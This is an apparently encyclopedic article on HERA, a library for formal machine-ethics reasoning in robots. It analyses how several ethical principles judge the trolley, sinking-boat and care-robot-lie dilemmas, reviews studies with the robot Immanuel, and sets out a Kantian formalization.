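# HERA: a software library for formal ethical reasoning in robots

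## How HERA represents a moral choice: the runaway trolley

HERA, short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents, is a software library for machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account. A programmer formally describes the actions available to an agent, what each action would bring about, what the agent would be aiming at, and how good or bad the results are. HERA then computes whether a chosen ethical principle permits each action. Each verdict is relative to one of the library's several principles. Felix Lindner and Bernhard Nebel of the University of Freiburg and Martin Mose Bentzen of the Technical University of Denmark presented HERA in 2017, mainly for use in robots.

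### Where the library came from

In *Towards meeting the central challenge in robot ethics*, Bentzen (2016) argued that the field's central challenge is the gap between engineering, which needs something it can implement, and moral philosophy, which is mostly informal. He proposed formal logic as the bridge, because it is precise enough to program and because philosophers who use it must decide what their concepts commit them to. *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas of social robots* (2016), which he presented at the same Aarhus conference, applies this approach to a rule for actions with both good and bad results. The principle of double effect permits harm as an unintended side effect of a good aim, if the harm is proportionate, but never as a means to that aim. Bentzen applied it to a dilemma from the work of the roboticist Alan Winfield, whose experiments had a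 robot decide how to keep a second robot, standing in for a human, from falling into a hole. He reduced the question of whether double effect permits an action to whether a certain formula is true, and HERA is built on that reduction.

Bentzen also thought that most civilian robots should follow a Pareto principle, on which an action must make things better for most of the people involved and worse for none. In disasters and war he allowed two looser standards, double effect and, in very remote cases, plain utilitarianism. He conceded that precise criteria for telling these contexts apart are hard to find.

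*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017), the paper that introduced HERA in full, drops this assignment of principles to contexts and gives three other reasons for equipping a robot with several principles. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel worry that robots that merely optimize might accept considerable harm because the final goal scores well. Their first reason is that a plan that passes several principles might be acceptable to more people. Second, when the principles disagree, the robot can hesitate, signal its uncertainty and ask a human. Third, designers can give different robots different moral personalities. The researchers treat the first reason as a conjecture, so they built Immanuel, a robot that discusses dilemmas with humans, partly to find out whether ethical machines need more than one theory.

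Few other systems of the time took this approach. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that about half used a single type of ethical theory and about a quarter combined two or more. They classed HERA as one of five hybrids in which no theory dominates, and called it "top-down", meaning that people supply its principles instead of having it learn them from data. They recorded no evaluation for HERA, which seems harsh because the 2017 paper works through three dilemmas and the survey elsewhere counts example scenarios as informal evaluation.

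### The trolley as a causal agency model

The first of those dilemmas is the best known in the literature. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can throw a switch to divert the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person.

HERA describes such a choice with a causal agency model, which has six parts: (A, C, F, I, u, W). A is the set of actions and C the set of consequences. Each is a variable that is either true or false. F contains the structural equations, the rules that fix whether a consequence occurs, given the actions and the other consequences. The function u assigns a utility, a whole number that is positive for good things and negative for bad ones. For the trolley the entries are these, with ¬ standing for "not":

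| Variable | Meaning | Structural equation | Utility if true | Utility if false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a1 | the bystander throws the switch | none, the choice sets it | 0 | – |
| a2 | the bystander refrains | none, the choice sets it | 0 | – |
| c1 | the one person dies | c1 := a1 | −1 | +1 |
| c2 | the five people die | c2 := ¬a1 | −5 | +5 |

The zeros for the two actions mean that neither throwing a switch nor standing still is good or bad in itself. The number for each consequence is the number of people who survive or die, positive for survivals and negative for deaths.

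W is the set of options. An option sets exactly one action to true and the rest to false, so the bystander has two options. Once the option is fixed, the equations determine all the other values. If the bystander throws the switch, c1 is true and c2 is false; otherwise, c1 is false and c2 is true.

The last component, I, lists what the agent intends in performing each action. For throwing the switch, the list is {a1, ¬c2}, meaning that the bystander intends to throw the switch and intends that the five not die. The list omits the death of the one, although the bystander foresees it. Lindner and colleagues require that an agent not intend both a thing and its opposite, that the list always include the action itself, and that the action have a causal influence on every consequence the agent intends. Within those limits, the modeller decides what to include. The library cannot infer an agent's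 intentions, and the verdict of the principle of double effect depends on them.

HERA also requires the equations to be free of cycles, so no two variables can affect each other, directly or through other variables. If c1 depended on c2 and c2 on c1, there might be no way to compute either. Without cycles, HERA can compute the consequences level by level, starting with those that depend only on actions, then those that also depend on first-level consequences, and so on. In the trolley case, all the consequences are on the first level.

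The format is a simplified form of Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern's causal networks, with every variable limited to true or false. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that adds background variables for facts outside the agent's control, such as whether it is day, and allows utilities that are not whole numbers.

### What counts as causing something

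Two of the principles HERA works with, double effect and a do-no-harm rule, depend on whether an action *caused* a consequence. Knowing that both happened isn't enough to establish this, so HERA tests it by intervention. It forces a variable to a chosen value, overriding the variable's equation, and checks what else changes. In a given option, y is a but-for cause of an effect φ if both are actually the case and an intervention that makes y false also makes φ false. In the paper's notation, these conditions are M,w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M{¬y},w ⊨ ¬φ, where M is the model, w is the option, and ⊨ means that the formula on the right holds there.

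Take the option in which the bystander throws the switch. The action a1 is true and so is c1, the one death. Force a1 to be false, and the equation c1 := a1 makes c1 false as well. Throwing the switch is therefore a but-for cause of the death. By the same test it is a but-for cause of the rescue, since with a1 forced to false the five die. (The formal definition of an intervention, read strictly, leaves every variable outside the intervention at its old value, which would stop any effect from spreading. The authors' own examples only come out right if the remaining equations run again, and that is plainly what they mean.)

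HERA calls a consequence direct if the action is a but-for cause of it. The name can mislead, because the causal chain between the two may have any number of links. Halpern later gave more elaborate definitions of causation to deal with peculiar cases, but the 2017 paper leaves these out as irrelevant to its purposes.

If the bystander refrains, a2 is true and the five die. Refraining is not a but-for cause of their deaths, because a2 appears in no structural equation. Forcing a2 to be false changes nothing else: a1 is still false, the trolley is still on the main track, and c2 is still true. Lindner and Möllney's 2019 paper, *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, makes this a general rule for HERA. The variable for refraining never appears in an equation, so refraining never causes anything. This is how the models separate causing harm from letting it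 happen.

Giving refraining its own variable, a2, is practical, because with three or more options "does not throw the switch" would no longer single out the agent who does nothing. But the moral result depends on the encoding. If the bystander refrains, *not throwing the switch*, ¬a1, is a but-for cause of the five deaths, because the five die but would live if a1 were true. The definition of a but-for cause admits negations like ¬a1, whereas the definition of a direct consequence considers only what follows from the variables themselves, so the deaths never count against the bystander. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die. The modeller adopts that view by writing c2 := ¬a1 and leaving a2 out; HERA does not derive it from the causal facts of the trolley case.

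### What the principles permit

Each ethical principle in HERA is a logical formula with placeholders for a model of the situation and an action. A program called a model checker fills these in and tests whether the formula holds. If it does, the principle permits the action. The output also lists which of the principle's conditions the action met and which it violated, so a robot can give reasons for its verdict.

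**The utilitarian principle** permits an option if no alternative has a higher total utility. It adds up the values of all consequences, including those that don't occur. Throwing the switch gives −1 for the one death and +5 for the five survivors, a total of 4. Refraining gives +1 − 5 = −4. The principle therefore permits throwing the switch and forbids refraining. The sum excludes intentions, causes and the value of the action itself.

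**The deontological principle** uses only that last value. Under Lindner and Möllney's definition, an action is permissible if it is good or neutral in itself, whatever its consequences. They apply the principle to a symmetric trolley problem with one person on each track, where both actions are permissible because both have utility 0. The number of people on each track doesn't affect this result, so both actions are also permissible in the classical case.

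In many ethics textbooks, by contrast, deontology forbids the bystander to act, as Lindner and Möllney acknowledge. They reply that HERA can reproduce this verdict if the modeller gives pulling the lever a negative utility, and that doing so is right for someone who holds that pulling the lever and causing the death are the same act. They conclude that a moral judgment depends on how one conceives of the situation as well as on the principle one applies. That is a fair point about human disagreement, but it leaves most of the moral judgment to the modeller. Kant and his successors wanted a theory to explain *why* an act is wrong in itself, whereas HERA's deontological principle takes the answer from a number that someone has already entered.

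**The Pareto principle**, which comes from economics, permits an option unless another option dominates it. In HERA, one option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, brings no bad consequence that the other avoids, and gains at least one good consequence or avoids at least one bad one. Throwing the switch does not dominate refraining, because it loses a good consequence of refraining, the survival of the one person. Refraining does not dominate throwing the switch either, because the five die if the switch is not thrown. The principle therefore permits both options.

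Only the signs of the utilities matter here, so the answer would be the same with five thousand people on the main track. Bentzen's 2016 version compared what happens to each person, while this one compares consequences. Lindner and colleagues name as a limitation that causal agency models contain no persons, though this makes little difference for the trolley because each consequence stands for a separate group of people. Lindner and colleagues justify keeping the Pareto principle alongside the utilitarian one by citing a psychological study, co-written by two of them, in which the two principles disagreed in exactly those dilemmas that participants rated as morally difficult. The trolley fits this pattern, since the utilitarian principle forbids refraining and the Pareto principle allows it.

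**The principle of double effect** is the most demanding of the four. An action has to meet five conditions:

1. The act itself is good or neutral.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The good outweighs the bad sufficiently to justify it.

Throwing the switch has utility 0, which satisfies the first condition. The bystander intends only ¬c2, the survival of the five, which has utility +5 and so satisfies the second and third. For the fourth, HERA translates "is a means to" as "is a but-for cause of" and checks whether the one death is a but-for cause of the rescue. It sets c1 to false while keeping the switch thrown, so that the person on the sidetrack survives. The five still survive, because c2 depends only on the switch. The death is therefore a side effect and not a means of saving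 them.

Changing one symbol in one equation would make double effect forbid the action. In the variant where someone pushes a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, the trolley stops only because it hits him, so the equation for the five deaths becomes c2 := ¬c1. Both options have the same outcomes as before, and the utilitarian total is still 4 against −4, so it does not capture a difference that many people feel strongly. But if c1 is now forced to be false, the five die. The one death has therefore become a but-for cause of the rescue, and double effect forbids the action.

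The fifth condition is the traditional demand for a proportionately grave reason. HERA requires the utilities of the action's direct consequences to total more than zero. Throwing the switch passes, with a total of −1 + 5 = 4. This result depends on counting the avoided deaths as consequences, although the paper's definition of a direct consequence mentions only variables that come out true. Read literally, that definition would leave only the single death in the sum, for a total of −1, and double effect would forbid throwing the switch. The result also depends on giving survival a positive utility. If a modeller scored deaths at −1 and −5 and survival at 0, the utilitarian ranking would be the same, but the third and fifth conditions would both fail. A total above zero is also a loose standard for "proportionate", since killing five to save six would meet it, although killing one to save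 one would not.

The 2017 paper gives two different answers on whether double effect permits refraining. Its table of results marks the principle "not applicable", and one passage explains that refraining has no direct consequences for the principle to assess. A later passage says that double effect permits both throwing the switch and refraining, because in both cases the intentions are virtuous and the harm is not part of the plan. The formal definition supports neither answer. An agent may intend only what its action influences, and refraining influences nothing, so an agent who refrains can never intend a good consequence, and the third condition fails. The fifth condition also fails, because with no consequences the total utility is zero. Applied mechanically, double effect would therefore forbid refraining in this and every other case, which nobody who defends the principle believes.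 The table's answer is the easiest to defend, but it means that a robot using only double effect could determine that it may throw the switch but not whether it may refrain.

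## The sinking boat, the care robot's lie and the robot Immanuel

In the second dilemma that Lindner and colleagues model, an overloaded boat with four people aboard is about to sink. If the crew throws the biggest person into the sea, he dies and the other three live. If the crew refrains, all four drown. The biggest person dies either way, whereas in the trolley case the choice determines who dies.

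With a1 for throwing him overboard, a2 for refraining and ∨ for "or", the model looks like this:

| Variable | Meaning | Structural equation | Utility if true | Utility if false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c1 | the boat sinks | c1 := ¬a1 | – | – |
| c2 | the biggest person dies | c2 := a1 ∨ c1 | −1 | +1 |
| c3 | the other three die | c3 := c1 | −3 | +3 |

The utilitarian principle permits only the throw, which totals −1 + 3 = 2 against −1 − 3 = −4 for refraining. The Pareto principle permitted both options in the trolley case, but here it forbids refraining because the throw dominates it. Refraining has no good consequence that the throw lacks, and the throw's one bad consequence, the man's death, also follows from refraining.

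Double effect also permits the throw, but Lindner and colleagues explain this oddly. They concede that the throw seems to violate the fourth condition, which rules out harm as a means, and reply that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death. If a1 is forced to be false, the boat sinks and he drowns anyway. But the fourth condition concerns whether the death brings about the rescue, not whether the throw brings about the death. The but-for test is also a poor way to settle the second question, because it misses any cause that has a backup. By that test, a poisoner does not cause a death if a gunman would have killed the victim a minute later.

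Halpern's fuller definition of causation handles such cases by allowing some variables to keep their actual values during the test. When the crew throws the man overboard, the boat stays afloat, so c1 is false. If c1 is held at false and a1 is also set to false, the equation c2 := a1 ∨ c1 makes c2 false, and the man lives. Under this definition, the throw does cause his death.

The verdict of double effect does not change after the correction. If the man went overboard but survived (a1 true, c2 false), the boat would still float, because c1 depends only on the throw, and the other three would still live. His death is therefore not what saves them. It does now count as a consequence of the throw in the fifth condition, which lowers the sum from 3 to −1 + 3 = 2, still above zero. The choice of definition matters more for HERA's do-no-harm principle, which forbids any action that causes something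 bad. This principle permits throwing the man overboard under the but-for test but forbids it under the fuller definition.

Some readers will still feel that the crew uses the man. HERA's result depends on separating his removal from his death, and a modeller could do the same in the footbridge case, where the man's body stops the trolley whether or not he dies. HERA's formalism therefore has what philosophers call the problem of closeness.

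### Whether people find the boat easier

*Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure* (Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues, 2017) predicts that people will find the boat easier to decide than the trolley, because the utilitarian and Pareto principles agree about the boat. It also uses a third dilemma, in which doctors can save either a pregnant woman or her triplets. This dilemma has the same causal structure as the trolley, so it should be about as hard.

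Sixty people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the dilemmas in pairs and chose the harder decision in each pair, assuming they should aim to save lives. They split 30 to 30 between the trolley and pregnancy dilemmas. The pregnancy dilemma was harder than the boat dilemma for 38 of them, and the trolley dilemma was harder than the boat dilemma for 44.

The results go in the predicted direction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The trolley result is clear, but the 38-to-22 split, which Kuhnert and colleagues report as significant at the 5% level, gives p = .052 in an exact two-sided binomial test. Participants then rated how much harder their chosen dilemma was on a scale from 0 to 100, and these ratings did not differ significantly between the two groups. The boat was also the only dilemma of its type in the comparisons. Kuhnert and colleagues had modelled a second one, in which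 the military can shoot down a hijacked airplane before it hits a populated area, but they did not include it. Something peculiar to the boat could therefore explain the result. For example, the instruction to save lives may have made the boat dilemma look easy, because the other option there saves nobody.

### The care robot's lie

The third dilemma has a longer causal chain. A care robot is supposed to get the elderly Mr Smith to exercise and eat healthily, but he is very unmotivated. The robot lies to him, saying that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. Lying (a1) produces a false belief (c1 := a1), which motivates Mr Smith (c2 := c1), so he exercises (c3 := c2) and becomes healthy (c4 := c3). Health has utility +5 and ill health −5. The robot intends only the lie and Mr Smith's health.

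The modeller still has to decide what is bad about lying. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, assigns a utility of −1 to the false belief and leaves the act neutral, while a deontologist assigns the −1 to the act of lying.

Double effect forbids the lie on both encodings, for different reasons. On the deontological encoding, the lie fails the first condition because the act is bad in itself. On the consequentialist encoding, it passes that condition, the conditions on intention (the robot does not intend the false belief) and the proportionality condition (−1 + 5 = 4). It fails the fourth condition because the robot uses something bad as a means. If c1 is forced to be false while the robot still tells the lie, Mr Smith doesn't believe it, stays unmotivated and doesn't exercise, so c4 becomes false too. The false belief is therefore a but-for cause of his health. Reaching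 the same verdict on both encodings is a point in favour of double effect. HERA's deontological principle would permit the lie on the consequentialist encoding, because its verdict depends only on the act.

The utilitarian principle permits the lie and forbids refraining. On the consequentialist encoding, the lie totals 4 and refraining −5. On the deontological encoding, the lie totals 5, because the principle leaves out the value of the act. The Pareto principle also permits the lie. Lindner and colleagues report that it permits refraining too, because lying gives Mr Smith his health and refraining spares him a false belief. That is true of the consequentialist encoding, but the deontological encoding moves the penalty from the belief to the act. Lying then has no bad consequence, so it dominates refraining and the Pareto principle forbids honesty. A modeller who moved the penalty to take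 lying more seriously would probably not expect this result.

HERA treats all four links of the chain alike, since each is a direct consequence of the lie. Human judgment seems more graded. *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, a doctoral thesis from Göttingen, reports that people can perceive a weaker causal connection between an action and a harm when the action causes the harm through a chain rather than directly.

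People also distinguish between kinds of robot lie. According to Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024), respondents in a study led by Andres Rosero approved, on average, of a robot lying about something other than itself, and 58% thought such a lie justified. They disapproved of robots that hid or faked an ability. Mr Smith's robot lies about its own fate, not its abilities, so the study doesn't settle how people would judge that lie.

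Many people would rather avoid the choice. In *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot*, Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues had a robot give four responses to a dilemma: utilitarian, deontological, fatalistic (it doesn't matter which option one takes) and creative. A creative response changes the situation so that some permissible option exists. For instance, the robot reminds Mr Smith how great life is with his grandchildren. Of the 200 online participants, 73 saw the lying dilemma. Of these, 57 preferred the creative response, 9 the deontological one and 4 the utilitarian one. In a dilemma about showing a child a forbidden film, 31 of 63 participants preferred the deontological response, more than chose any other.

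The preference for creativity in Mr Smith's case is unsurprising because, in the researchers' model, the reminder motivates him as reliably as the lie and has no drawbacks, although the story describes him as very hard to motivate. The result is still awkward for a library that evaluates only the options someone has listed.

### Immanuel and its explanations

The robot in these videos was Immanuel, a 3D-printed head based on the InMoov design. It can turn, move its eyes, and move its jaw in time with synthesized speech. Its name is a loose acronym for "Interactive Moral Machine Based on Multiple Ethical Principles".

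Immanuel explains a verdict by combining the model checker's list of met and violated conditions with stored sentence patterns and head movements. Lindner and colleagues added the head movements to make the robot seem to be thinking. The lie violates the fourth condition of double effect, so Immanuel can tell a listener that the principle doesn't allow lying because it would use a bad means.

Such a sentence gives the violated condition but not the particular facts behind it. Lindner and Möllney wrote a procedure that extracts those facts from the logical formula for the principle. Their example is the trolley with one person on each track, judged by the do-no-harm principle, which forbids pulling the lever. The procedure looks for two kinds of reason:

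- A *sufficient* reason is a smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict. Here it is that the death of the person on the sidetrack is bad and that pulling the lever causes it.
- A *necessary* reason is one without which the verdict would have been different. Here each of those two facts is necessary, because the principle would permit pulling the lever if the death were not bad or if pulling did not cause it.

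Sufficient reasons are the formula's prime implicants, the shortest "and" statements that make it true, and necessary reasons are its prime implicates, the shortest "or" statements that follow from it. For a prohibition, the procedure applies both definitions to the negated formula. It uses an automatic solver to find every combination of facts that would make the formula true, discards impossible ones (such as an act that is both good and bad), and removes from the rest any facts the verdict does not depend on.

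To produce a short explanation, HERA searches for a necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one, an idea adapted from the philosopher J. L. Mackie's account of causes. It can then output that pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the second person's death.

This method fails when each of several reasons is enough for the verdict on its own. If pulling the lever killed both people, either death would be enough to forbid it, so neither would be necessary, and there would be no necessary reason that is also part of a sufficient one. Lindner and Möllney call this overdetermination, and their program has to use one of the other kinds of reason instead. The but-for test fails in the boat case for much the same reason, because removing one factor changes nothing if another is enough to produce the result.

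The procedure was also slow, taking several minutes on a desktop computer to explain a verdict of the principle of double effect on the one-against-one trolley, far too long for a conversation. A correct reason can also be inappropriate to give. Lindner and Möllney borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker, in which someone visits a friend in hospital. "Visiting is not bad" is a true explanation under the deontological principle, but the friend would hope to hear that the visitor cares.

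### How people respond to the robot

In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) had participants talk with Immanuel about whether lying is permissible in a given situation. The robot first signalled uncertainty, then disagreed with the participant, and finally asked for a justification. Participants who tended towards utilitarian judgments were more certain of their view at the start than those who tended towards deontological ones, but this difference was gone by the end. Both groups included people who defended the lie and people who argued against it.

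The variety of arguments is the more useful finding for HERA, because it suggests that a robot cannot predict someone's view of a lie from a general label such as "utilitarian". Such labels are also doubtful. In Conway and Kahane's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, the psychologist Paul Conway argues that responses to dilemmas don't show whether laypeople are deontologists or utilitarians, although they can help researchers study the processes behind moral judgment. Because the robot challenged participants whatever view they took, we can't tell how much its disagreement, rather than simply having to give reasons, contributed to the vanishing difference.

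HERA's designers expected the ability to signal uncertainty to be one benefit of giving a robot several principles. Stellmach and Lindner's pilot study, *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot*, found a possible drawback. Eighty German-speaking participants watched a video in which Immanuel described the footbridge dilemma and said that it would push the man. The robot spoke confidently in the version shown to 45 of them. In the version shown to the other 35, it said "hm" and "probably", paused, turned its head from side to side and looked at the viewer less.

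Stellmach and Lindner had predicted that people would blame the hesitant robot more. Across all participants, the difference narrowly missed significance (p = .052), and the median rating was 4 out of 5 in both groups. They then excluded the 27 people who had already heard of trolley problems, because these participants might have made up their minds without listening closely. Among the remaining 53, the median was 5 for the hesitant robot and 3.5 for the confident one (p = .029). Because they excluded these people after the main test had missed significance, the pilot result is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding. The share of people who thought pushing the man was wrong was similar for the hesitant robot (77%) and the confident one (73%).

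Stellmach and Lindner's 2019 article of the same name added a second experiment, which suggested that people blamed the hesitant robot more because it seemed more human. That makes the effect more credible, but in both experiments participants watched a video of the robot suggesting a decision. In the pilot that decision was always to push the man, which 66 of the 80 participants said they would not do themselves. People might react differently to a robot that hesitates and then asks its user for guidance, as HERA's designers had in mind.

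None of these studies can show that a HERA verdict is morally right. The pilot did not test the reasoning software either, because the researchers scripted the robot's words and movements. The studies measured what people said, and a robot's moral talk may have little effect on what people do. Kim, Wen and colleagues (2021) gave people a chance to cheat in a die-rolling game after a human or a robot had advised them to be honest. One kind of advice, based on Confucian role ethics, reduced cheating when a human gave it, but none of the advice worked when the robot gave it.

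### When the robot doesn't know what people value

In every model so far, a person entered the utilities. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) credits HERA with more ethical flexibility than other systems, but objects more generally that a human has to build its causal models in advance and that the agent cannot revise them in response to new information, contexts or environments.

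The 2017 paper already contained a partial reply, the *doxastic causal agency model*. This is a set of causal agency models, each with a probability that represents how strongly the robot believes the model is correct. Lindner and colleagues illustrate it with "cake or death", a problem from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong. A robot can bake people a cake or kill three people, and it doesn't know which is good. Cake is worth +1 or −1 and the three deaths +3 or −3, which makes four possible models. At the start, the robot considers them equally likely.

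The robot learns by watching people praise or sanction things. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and anything else with probability 0.2, and that they sanction bad things with the same reliability. When it sees someone praise a cake, it multiplies the probability of each model in which cake is good by 0.8 and that of each other model by 0.2, giving 0.20 and 0.05. It then rescales the four models' probabilities so that they add up to 1. Next it sees someone sanction a killing and updates in the same way.

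| Model | Start | After praise for cake | After sanction for killing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1: cake bad, deaths bad | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| M2: cake good, deaths bad | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| M3: cake bad, deaths good | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| M4: cake good, deaths good | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

To decide how confident it should be that an action is permissible under a given principle, the robot adds up the probabilities of the models in which that principle permits it. The utilitarian principle permits baking in M1, where cake is the lesser evil, and in M2, so the robot's confidence should be 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80. Double effect permits baking only in M2 and M4, where cake is good. The Pareto principle permits it in every model except M3.

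| Principle | Baking: start, after praise, after sanction | Killing: start, after praise, after sanction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | 0.50, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.50, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.75, 0.90, 0.96 | 0.75, 0.60, 0.36 |

The praise for cake doesn't change the utilitarian figures. Three deaths outweigh one cake, so the utilitarian verdict depends only on whether deaths are good or bad. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing whether human utilitarians also find the first observation less informative.

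All three principles end up favouring the cake, but the robot still assigns a 0.36 probability that killing is permissible under the Pareto principle. The paper sets no threshold for how confident a robot must be before it acts. One would want a much stricter threshold for killing than for baking, and choosing it would be another moral decision for the designer.

This answers Nallur on the utilities but on little else. People still write the actions, consequences, equations and candidate models, and the robot can only shift its belief among those candidates. It could not learn that people are indifferent to cake, for example, unless someone had added a model in which cake has utility 0. The list of models also grows quickly, since ten consequences that might each be good or bad would require 1,024 of them. Lindner and colleagues acknowledged that building models by hand was a limitation and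 hoped that robots would eventually acquire them by observing actions or talking with people. Two years later, in the study of creative responses, the researchers still wrote both the original dilemmas and the creative ways out of them by hand.

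## Kant's humanity formula in code: flowers, a false promise and a drowning woman

HERA's first models could not express Immanuel Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, because they contained no persons. They recorded whether an outcome was good or bad, but not for whom. The rule is the second formulation of the categorical imperative, Kant's basic principle of morality, in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). It requires an agent to treat humanity, in oneself and in others, never merely as a means but always also as an end. To apply it, a program needs information about whom an action affects and whether the agent's aims include their good.

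In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) built on causal models because these suit the second formulation's reasoning about means and ends. They thought the formulation still appeals to modern people, many of whom see something wrong in using others without considering how it affects them.

### Persons, goals and effects

The extended format, a Kantian causal agency model, has eight parts: (A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W). The actions, consequences, structural equations and options work much as before, and B holds background facts. Three parts are specific to the Kantian rule:

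- P is the set of moral patients, the people whose treatment counts morally in the situation, including the agent.
- G lists the goals of each action.
- K, the affect relation, records who is better or worse off through what. The entry (alice_happy, Alice, +) means that Alice's happiness is good for Alice.

The model has no utilities. K gives the direction of an effect but not its size, so the model does not distinguish a scratch from a death.

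An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none affects them negatively. Lindner and Bentzen give two definitions of treating someone as a means. Under Reading 1, an action treats a person as a means if something it brings about affects the person and is a but-for cause of one of its goals. Reading 2 requires only that something the action brings about affects the person. Under both readings, the action itself counts as something it brings about, and the effect on the person can be good or bad.

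The rule then permits an action if it treats as an end everyone whom it treats as a means:

⋀ₚ (Meansₙ(p) → End(p))

Here p ranges over the moral patients and n is the chosen reading, 1 or 2.

### Flowers for Alice

Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. The equations are alice_happy := give_flowers and celia_happy := alice_happy. Each woman's happiness is good for her, and Bob's only goal is celia_happy.

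Suppose Bob hands over the flowers but an intervention makes alice_happy false. Celia is then unhappy too, so Alice's happiness is a but-for cause of Bob's goal, Celia's happiness. Alice's happiness also affects Alice, so Bob treats her as a means under both readings. His goal doesn't benefit her, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and the rule forbids the gift.

The gift harms nobody and pleases two people. Utilitarianism and double effect would permit it, and Lindner and Bentzen knew of no formalized principle other than the humanity formula that could forbid an action with no bad effects. If the modeller adds alice_happy to Bob's goals, the formula permits the gift.

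A rule about people's aims should respond to a change of aims, even when the flowers, the equations and both women's happiness are unchanged. A Bob who also cares about Alice isn't merely using her. The change may still seem too easy, because HERA relies on the programmer's list of aims and has no test of whether Bob cares. One could test a human Bob, for instance by seeing whether he still brings flowers when Celia is away.

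Lindner and Bentzen's own examples have the same weakness. Under the rule, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among their goals, and someone fighting off a would-be murderer must aim to keep the murderer out of jail. They offer these examples to show how demanding the rule is, but a programmer can meet the demand by adding one goal to a list. Restating goals fails only when the action brings the person affected no benefit that the programmer could list, or when a goal that harms that person has to stay.

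### Suicide, amputation and the false promise

Kant himself used suicide and the false promise as examples of strict duties. Lindner and Bentzen add amputation for contrast.

| Case | Structural equation | Effects on people | Goal | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suicide | dead := suicide | the act: Bob + | dead | forbidden |
| Amputation | survives := amputate | the act: Bob −; survival: Bob + | survives | permitted |
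| False promise | keeps_money := borrow | borrowing and keeping the money: Bob +, Alice − | keeps_money | forbidden |

In the suicide case, Bob is in so much pain that he wants to die. The act affects him and causes his goal, so he treats himself as a means. Lindner and Bentzen argue that he does not also treat himself as an end, because death destroys him and so cannot benefit him. The act is therefore impermissible, and would still be if it affected him negatively. Amputating a leg to survive is permitted because the goal is good for him, although double effect, strictly applied, never allows a bad means.

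The rule forbids Bob's suicide only because the model leaves out what he wants from death. If the modeller added relief from pain as a consequence, marked it as good for Bob and made it his goal, the case would have the same pattern as the amputation and the rule would permit it. The modeller can rule this out only by adding the philosophical claim that nobody can benefit from their own death.

In the false promise example, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending to keep the money forever. Borrowing affects Alice and brings about Bob's goal, which harms her. Adding a goal that benefits her would not make the action permissible, because no goal may affect her negatively. But the rule would permit the fraud if a modeller made Bob's goal simply *having* the money, treated the failure to repay as a side effect, and added Alice's pleasure in helping as a second goal.

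The model also leaves out the deception. If Bob took the money from Alice's purse, only the name of the action would change in the model. Kant explains that the lender "cannot possibly consent to my way of behaving toward him". Kleingeld bases her interpretation on this remark in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'*. She argues that an agent uses others merely as means unless the agent, as a matter of principle, makes that use conditional on their genuine consent. Kantian causal agency models do not represent consent, so a surgeon who saves a man's life by amputating his leg against his will would pass, as Bob does. That is an odd result for a rule about humanity, since Kant used the word, as Kleingeld explains, to mean the capacity to act on rational principles and set one's own ends.

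### The trolley under two readings

The two readings disagree about the trolley case, as Bentzen and Lindner (2018) explain in the conference version of the paper. Reading 1 permits the bystander to pull the lever. The death of the person on the sidetrack does not save the five, so the bystander does not treat that person as a means. Reading 2 forbids pulling the lever because doing so affects that person and the goal does not benefit them. Both readings permit refraining.

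The authors think Reading 1 is closer to what people ordinarily mean by using someone, and Reading 2 closer to what some expect of Kantian ethics. They leave the choice to the modeller. Reading 2 forbids an agent from knowingly benefiting someone without aiming to, a consequence they do not discuss. If Bob plays the piano for his own pleasure and knows that his neighbour enjoys it, he must make the neighbour's enjoyment one of his goals. This requirement covers only effects the agent knows about, so a robot with a poorer model of its surroundings has fewer duties.

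The verdict under Reading 1 depends on whether the modeller attaches the harm to an act or to its consequences. The trolley model attaches it to the death, while the false promise model attaches it partly to the act of borrowing. If the modeller recorded pulling the lever as bad for the person on the sidetrack, the act would both affect that person and cause the rescue, so Reading 1 would forbid it too. Being able to choose where to record the harm is useful in the sinking boat case. Being thrown overboard is plausibly bad for the man whether or not he dies, and if the modeller records it that way, the rule forbids the throw, which double effect permitted. The choice would be less useful to a modeller who had no firm view about which description was right.

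### The drowning woman and the wasted talent

Alice is drowning, and Bob, who has everything he needs, does nothing. The equation is drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue, meaning that Alice drowns if there is an accident and Bob does not rescue her. The accident is a background fact. In HERA, refraining never causes anything, so Bob does not treat Alice as a means, and the rule permits him to let her drown.

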